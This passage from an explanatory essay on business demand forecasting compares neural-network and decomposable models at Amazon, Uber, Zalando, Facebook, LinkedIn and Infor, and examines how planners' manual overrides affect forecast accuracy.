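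The PCAOB reports that its inspectors continue to see audits that failed to identify the important assumptions, even in ordinary estimates. Auditors still have to search for these assumptions when a model's workings are visible, although the search is easier.

An independent estimate can be simple. Suppose a company holds 10,000 mattresses that cost $200 each, and its LSTM predicts that 9,000 will sell. If the rest are worthless, the company must write off $200,000. An auditor who uses exponential smoothing might predict sales of 8,700 and a write-off of $260,000. She can then judge whether the $60,000 difference matters for the accounts and, if it does, ask the company to justify its higher forecast.

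## What companies run, and how planners change the forecasts

Several large companies have described the forecasting systems they use and why they chose them. Amazon, Uber and the fashion retailer Zalando adopted neural networks to forecast very large numbers of series, while Facebook, LinkedIn and another team at Uber built decomposable tools. Unlike most case reports, these accounts cover systems in regular use. However, companies publish them partly to advertise their work and attract staff, and rarely describe systems they gave up.

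### Amazon's route to neural networks

In 2008, Amazon forecast demand with textbook statistical methods, according to Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's forecasting algorithm*. These methods worked for products with steady sales but not for new or highly seasonal ones, so the team added separate components for seasons, price cuts and the range around each forecast. The combined system became very hard to maintain. The team then trained a random forest on products from many categories together, but people still had to design its inputs by hand.

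Interns at Amazon built recurrent networks in 2014 and 2015 that did not beat the random forest, although the company had far more data than most. A feed-forward network beat it after the team trained the network on the same error measure used to judge the forecasts. A design published in 2018 drew on recurrent and convolutional networks, used no hand-designed inputs, and outperformed a dozen older systems. Its successor in 2020 was a transformer.

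Amazon Science reports a "15-fold improvement in forecast accuracy" from the feed-forward network but does not name the error measure. If it were the average percentage error, this would mean a fall from 30% to 2%, for example, which is hard to believe for individual products. The team also benefited from a simpler system, because it could start retiring its many separate models.

In 2025, Amazon introduced a foundation model whose inputs include weather patterns and holiday schedules. Amazon says the model helped improve regional forecasts by 20% and long-range national forecasts of demand during sales events by 10%. Retail Dive reported that the company was using it in the United States, Canada, Mexico and Brazil.

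Amazon forecast total retail demand differently from demand for individual products, according to a conference talk by Januschowski (2017), who worked there at the time. For total demand, many econometricians worked on a few series, looked years ahead and often intervened in the forecast. They wanted to specify the model's structure and examine each effect. For individual products, each scientist was responsible for millions of series, and the system ran at least daily with little human involvement.

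### Networks at Uber and Zalando

Uber needed to predict demand for rides on days such as New Year's Eve, but its records included only a handful of them. *Engineering Extreme Event Forecasting at Uber with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Smyl, Shanmugam and Laptev, 2017) describes training one LSTM on many cities at once to deal with this. A plain LSTM was no better than the existing method because it could not distinguish between the series. The researchers added a module that summarizes each series and passes the summary to the forecasting network. This improved sMAPE by 14% over the plain LSTM.

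On five years of daily trips in American cities, Uber's new model was 2–18% more accurate around major holidays than its previous one. Smyl and colleagues did not compare it with Prophet, which had appeared four months earlier. They say a neural network is more likely to beat classical methods when a company has many series, when they are long and when they are correlated. The mattress brand had six years of daily orders but only four products.

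Uber also used LSTMs to monitor millions of internal metrics for unusual values. An earlier network had raised many false alarms on holidays because it could not estimate its own uncertainty. Zhu and Laptev (2017), in *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber*, solved this by running the trained network repeatedly with different units switched off at random. The spread of the results measures how unsure the network is, and its errors on held-out data measure the ordinary noise:

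total uncertainty = √(spread² + noise²)

If the spread is 3 and the noise is 4, they combine to give 5, and the system raises an alarm when a value differs from the forecast by more than about 10. Nobody has to defend such a forecast in a planning meeting, so it matters less that the network has no readable parts.

Zalando uses its forecasts to set discounts. It orders much of its stock before the season and cannot reorder it, so cutting prices is the main way to avoid leftover clothes. Much of the catalog is also new each season and has little or no sales history. Kunz, Birr and colleagues (*Deep Learning based Forecasting*, 2023) chose a global network because it can learn from other products and earlier seasons. The network is a transformer that Zalando has used in different versions since 2019.

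The forecasts cover 26 weeks and 15 discount levels for each article in each country, up to 5.5 billion figures. An optimization program then chooses the discounts. The researchers built the network on the assumption that a larger discount never lowers demand. Without it, the network could learn the opposite from past sales, since shops often discount products that are selling badly.

They compared the network with other methods on clothing sales in Germany over ten weeks in 2022, forecasting one week ahead. Their error measure gives more weight to expensive items.

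| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Zalando's transformer | 0.449 |
| LightGBM | 0.489 |
| DeepAR | 0.593 |
| Last week's value | 0.603 |

DeepAR barely beat the naive forecast, though Kunz and colleagues do not say how carefully they tuned DeepAR. During the end-of-season sale, the naive forecast had an error of 0.877, compared with 0.491 for the transformer. LightGBM trained much faster than the transformer but had a larger bias.

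Training the transformer took about 45 hours and cost about $275. Zalando found that retraining weekly gave the most accurate forecasts, and doing so would cost about $14,300 a year. That is a small expense for a retailer with a million articles but far too much for most companies with four products.

The researchers also varied the number of articles used for training, with up to four years of history. The network started to beat the naive forecast when trained on 0.2% to 6.6% of about 760,000 articles (roughly 1,500 to 50,000), depending on the starting date. A smaller network might need fewer, but the result suggests that a company with a few hundred products could not simply copy Zalando's model.

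### Tools with visible parts

Facebook built Prophet because it needed more forecasts than its skilled analysts could produce. In their announcement, Taylor and Letham say Prophet often replaced a standard R package that left users to choose among many methods. They report that Facebook used the forecasts for decisions and in product features, but they do not say how many series Prophet covered or how much accuracy improved.

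LinkedIn relied on spreadsheet rules, simple regressions and expert opinion before it built Greykite. *Greykite* gives trust as one reason for the design, because managers asked why a forecast had changed or whether it included the latest product launch. The developers judged DeepAR hard to interpret and hard to correct with expert knowledge. They reported no test of DeepAR's accuracy, so LinkedIn may have given up some accuracy for a model that was easier to interpret, without knowing how much.

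LinkedIn's developers compared their model, Silverkite, with Prophet. On LinkedIn's revenue metrics, Silverkite's error was 75% lower. On public daily series, its mean absolute scaled error (MASE) was 38% lower than Prophet's one day ahead and 21% lower 30 days ahead. Unlike Prophet, Silverkite uses recent values, which help most at short horizons. It also allows seasonal patterns to change over time. The developers ran these tests themselves, but the results show that a company can improve considerably on Prophet with a model whose components can still be inspected.

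Uber's marketing team built Orbit, which divides a series into trend, seasonality and the effects of advertising channels. The team uses the channel effects to measure its advertising and plan budgets, because a forecast alone would not show a manager which channel to cut. *Introducing Orbit, An Open Source Package for Time Series Inference and Forecasting* (Yang, Elkin and Pan, 2021) reports improvements of 12–60% over other models, including Prophet and seasonal ARIMA, on 55 Uber series and 1,787 series from M3 and M4. Orbit's models are forms of exponential smoothing, so the result is consistent with independent tests in which ETS was more accurate than Prophet.

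Uber therefore used LSTMs and a decomposable tool for different purposes, but it also worked on combining the two approaches. Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua wrote that Uber was developing versions of the M4 competition's winning hybrid model for its own use.

| System | Reported scale | What the forecast helps decide | Company reported using it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's foundation model | Hundreds of millions of products a day | Where to place stock | 2025 |
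| Uber's LSTM for holidays | Thousands of series in training | Driver supply and budgets | 2017 |
| Zalando's transformer | Up to 1 million articles in 14 countries | Discounts | 2023 |
| Facebook's Prophet | Not stated | Capacity and business goals | 2017 |
| LinkedIn's Greykite | Over 30 advertising metrics and hundreds of computing services | Revenue targets and server capacity | 2022 |
| Uber's Orbit | 55 company series in its test | Marketing budgets | 2021 |

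The networks mostly supply forecasts to other software, while people read many of the forecasts from the decomposable tools. But a decomposable model can also run without human review. LinkedIn also uses Greykite's forecasts to adjust server capacity automatically, hundreds of times a day.

All three open-source tools are still available in 2026. Duong, Taylor and Letham updated the R version of Prophet in January, and Taylor and Letham updated the Python version in October. Orbit 1.1.5.0 dates from March, according to pepy.tech's *orbit-ml*, and Uber's *Orbit* describes the package as stable. The latest version of *Greykite* is 1.1.0. New releases show that someone maintains the software, but not that Facebook, Uber or LinkedIn still uses it for planning.

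### A simplified Prophet in planning software

Many companies use whatever methods their planning software includes, and a method named after a well-known model may differ from the original. The software company Infor offers a method based on Prophet, with Fourier seasonality and holiday effects. Infor's *Auto PROPHET* explains that the developers left out the Bayesian priors that stop Prophet's trend from following noise. Infor therefore recommends at most one changepoint, though elsewhere on the same page it recommends none.

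With no changepoints, the trend is one straight line through the whole record. In the earlier Black Friday example, growth sped up on day 600 and the trend reached 1,000 orders on Black Friday. A straight line fitted to that trend by least squares would reach only about 904 orders. The forecast would be stable but would miss much of the recent growth.

Using one changepoint may also make the trend jump. The formula Infor prints applies the new slope to all the time since the start of the record, not just since the changepoint. If the slope rose from 0.2 to 0.5 orders a day on day 600, the trend would jump by 0.3 × 600 = 180 orders that day. The software may correct for this, but a company should check the plot for a jump before using the option.

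Infor says that its method takes less than a second, that Prophet in Python takes three to five seconds, and that the two differ by 3–5%. Infor does not say which is more accurate. A company that reports poor results with "Prophet" may have tested a version like Infor's.

### What surveys of forecasters report

The systems at Amazon and LinkedIn are unusual. *Forecasting* calls exponential smoothing one of the workhorses of business forecasting, and surveys suggest that judgment is just as common. In a 2007 survey of 149 forecasters by Robert Fildes and Paul Goodwin, about a quarter relied on judgment alone and another quarter on statistical methods alone. The other half combined the two, usually by adjusting a statistical forecast. In a 2015 survey by Fildes and Fotios Petropoulos, about 16% used judgment alone and more than half combined it with statistics.

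Both surveys are older than Prophet, so they cannot show how many companies chose it over an LSTM. People who answer forecasting surveys probably work at companies that take forecasting seriously, so the results may understate how many businesses rely on a manager's guess in a spreadsheet. The surveys also count each respondent equally, although one Amazon scientist may be responsible for more series than all the other respondents together.

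By their own accounts, Facebook lacked skilled analysts, and many of the people who needed forecasts at LinkedIn had no training in forecasting. A shortage of skills makes any method harder to use, especially an LSTM, which has more settings and more ways to fail. Companies without these skills can buy forecasts instead. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells one that combines several models, including its own pretrained model.

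### Which overrides help

If most companies adjust their forecasts, the final figure depends only partly on the model. The best-known field evidence comes from a 2009 study by Fildes, Goodwin and others, who collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. At three of the four, planners' adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average.

Large changes to the forecasts produced most of the benefit, while small ones often reduced accuracy. A likely reason is that planners make a large change when they know something specific, such as a big order from a customer, but may make a small one because the figure looks slightly wrong. Laboratory participants were more willing to use a model if they could make small changes to its forecasts, but judging by the field records, such changes rarely improve accuracy.

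Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve the forecast than downward ones, and planners more often raised the forecast when they should have lowered it than the reverse. This fits sales managers' incentive to keep products in stock. If that incentive explains the pattern, the planner may not be making a mistake, because the number she enters is a stock target.

Naghmeh Khosrowabadi, Kai Hoberg and Christina Imdahl (2022) found a similar pattern in planners' changes to machine learning forecasts at a retailer. Large upward changes were common but generally inaccurate, while large downward changes were rarer and generally more accurate. Planners' bias toward high forecasts seems to have persisted even with better models.

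Part of the advantage of downward changes may come from how companies record sales. If a planner lowers the forecast, the company stocks less. If the product then sells out, recorded sales end up close to the low forecast, even if customers wanted more.

Recorded sales understate demand when sizes run out, so Zalando estimates the missing demand. Suppose sizes L and XL normally make up 30% of an article's sales, and both are out of stock in a week when the other sizes sell 70 items. The system estimates total demand at 70 / 0.7 = 100 items. A company that measures its planners against recorded sales alone could wrongly conclude that they should cut forecasts more often.

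### How overrides can erase a small gain

Suppose a company replaces its old model with an LSTM and the average error falls from 100 units to 98. Planners then change 40% of the LSTM's forecasts, which raises the average error on those forecasts by 5%. If those forecasts also had an average error of 98 units before the changes, the overall average rises to 98 × (1 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 99.96 units, and the company loses almost all of the gain.

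Even harmless overrides make the choice of model matter less. Suppose Prophet forecasts 1,000 units and an LSTM forecasts 1,040. If a planner expects 900 and averages her figure with the model's, she enters 950 with Prophet or 970 with the LSTM, which halves the difference from 40 units to 20. At the mattress brand, where the LSTM was within 1–2% of Prophet, planners' habits could easily have affected the final plan more than the choice of model.

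A company can find out which planner changes improve its forecasts by saving the model's forecast, the planner's final figure and the actual sales for every product. It can then compare the model's errors with the planner's, grouped by the size and direction of the change. If small changes make forecasts worse, managers could ask planners to give a reason for each one. A rule that allows only large changes would be riskier, since a planner who wanted to add 5% might add 15% to get the change accepted.

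### Why companies' choices do not reveal their reasons

Amazon had hundreds of millions of products, a forecasting team that grew from ten people to almost 200, and plenty of computing power. Any of these would make a neural network more attractive. A small manufacturer has few products, no forecasting specialists and planners who examine every figure. If it chooses Prophet, we cannot tell whether the reason is data, cost or trust, because all three favor that choice.

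Comparing teams within one company only partly solves this. Uber's marketing and monitoring teams had access to the same engineers and computers, but the marketing team had fewer series and also needed to see the effect of each advertising channel. Januschowski's two kinds of forecast at Amazon differ in the same two ways, since people closely examine the forecasts for a few series and leave those for millions of series to software.

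Companies' stated reasons help explain their choice of model, but a team may have thought of its reason after choosing. A team may also find it easier to tell managers that a neural network is a black box than to admit that none of its members know how to build one.

A company's choice of model is more informative when different considerations favor different models. A retailer with 30,000 products and a large engineering team has the data and skills for a global network. If it still chooses a decomposable model because its planners review the forecasts, trust is a more plausible reason than data or cost. If a small company tests a pretrained forecaster, finds it more accurate than Prophet and still rejects it, the reason can't be training time or a lack of data.
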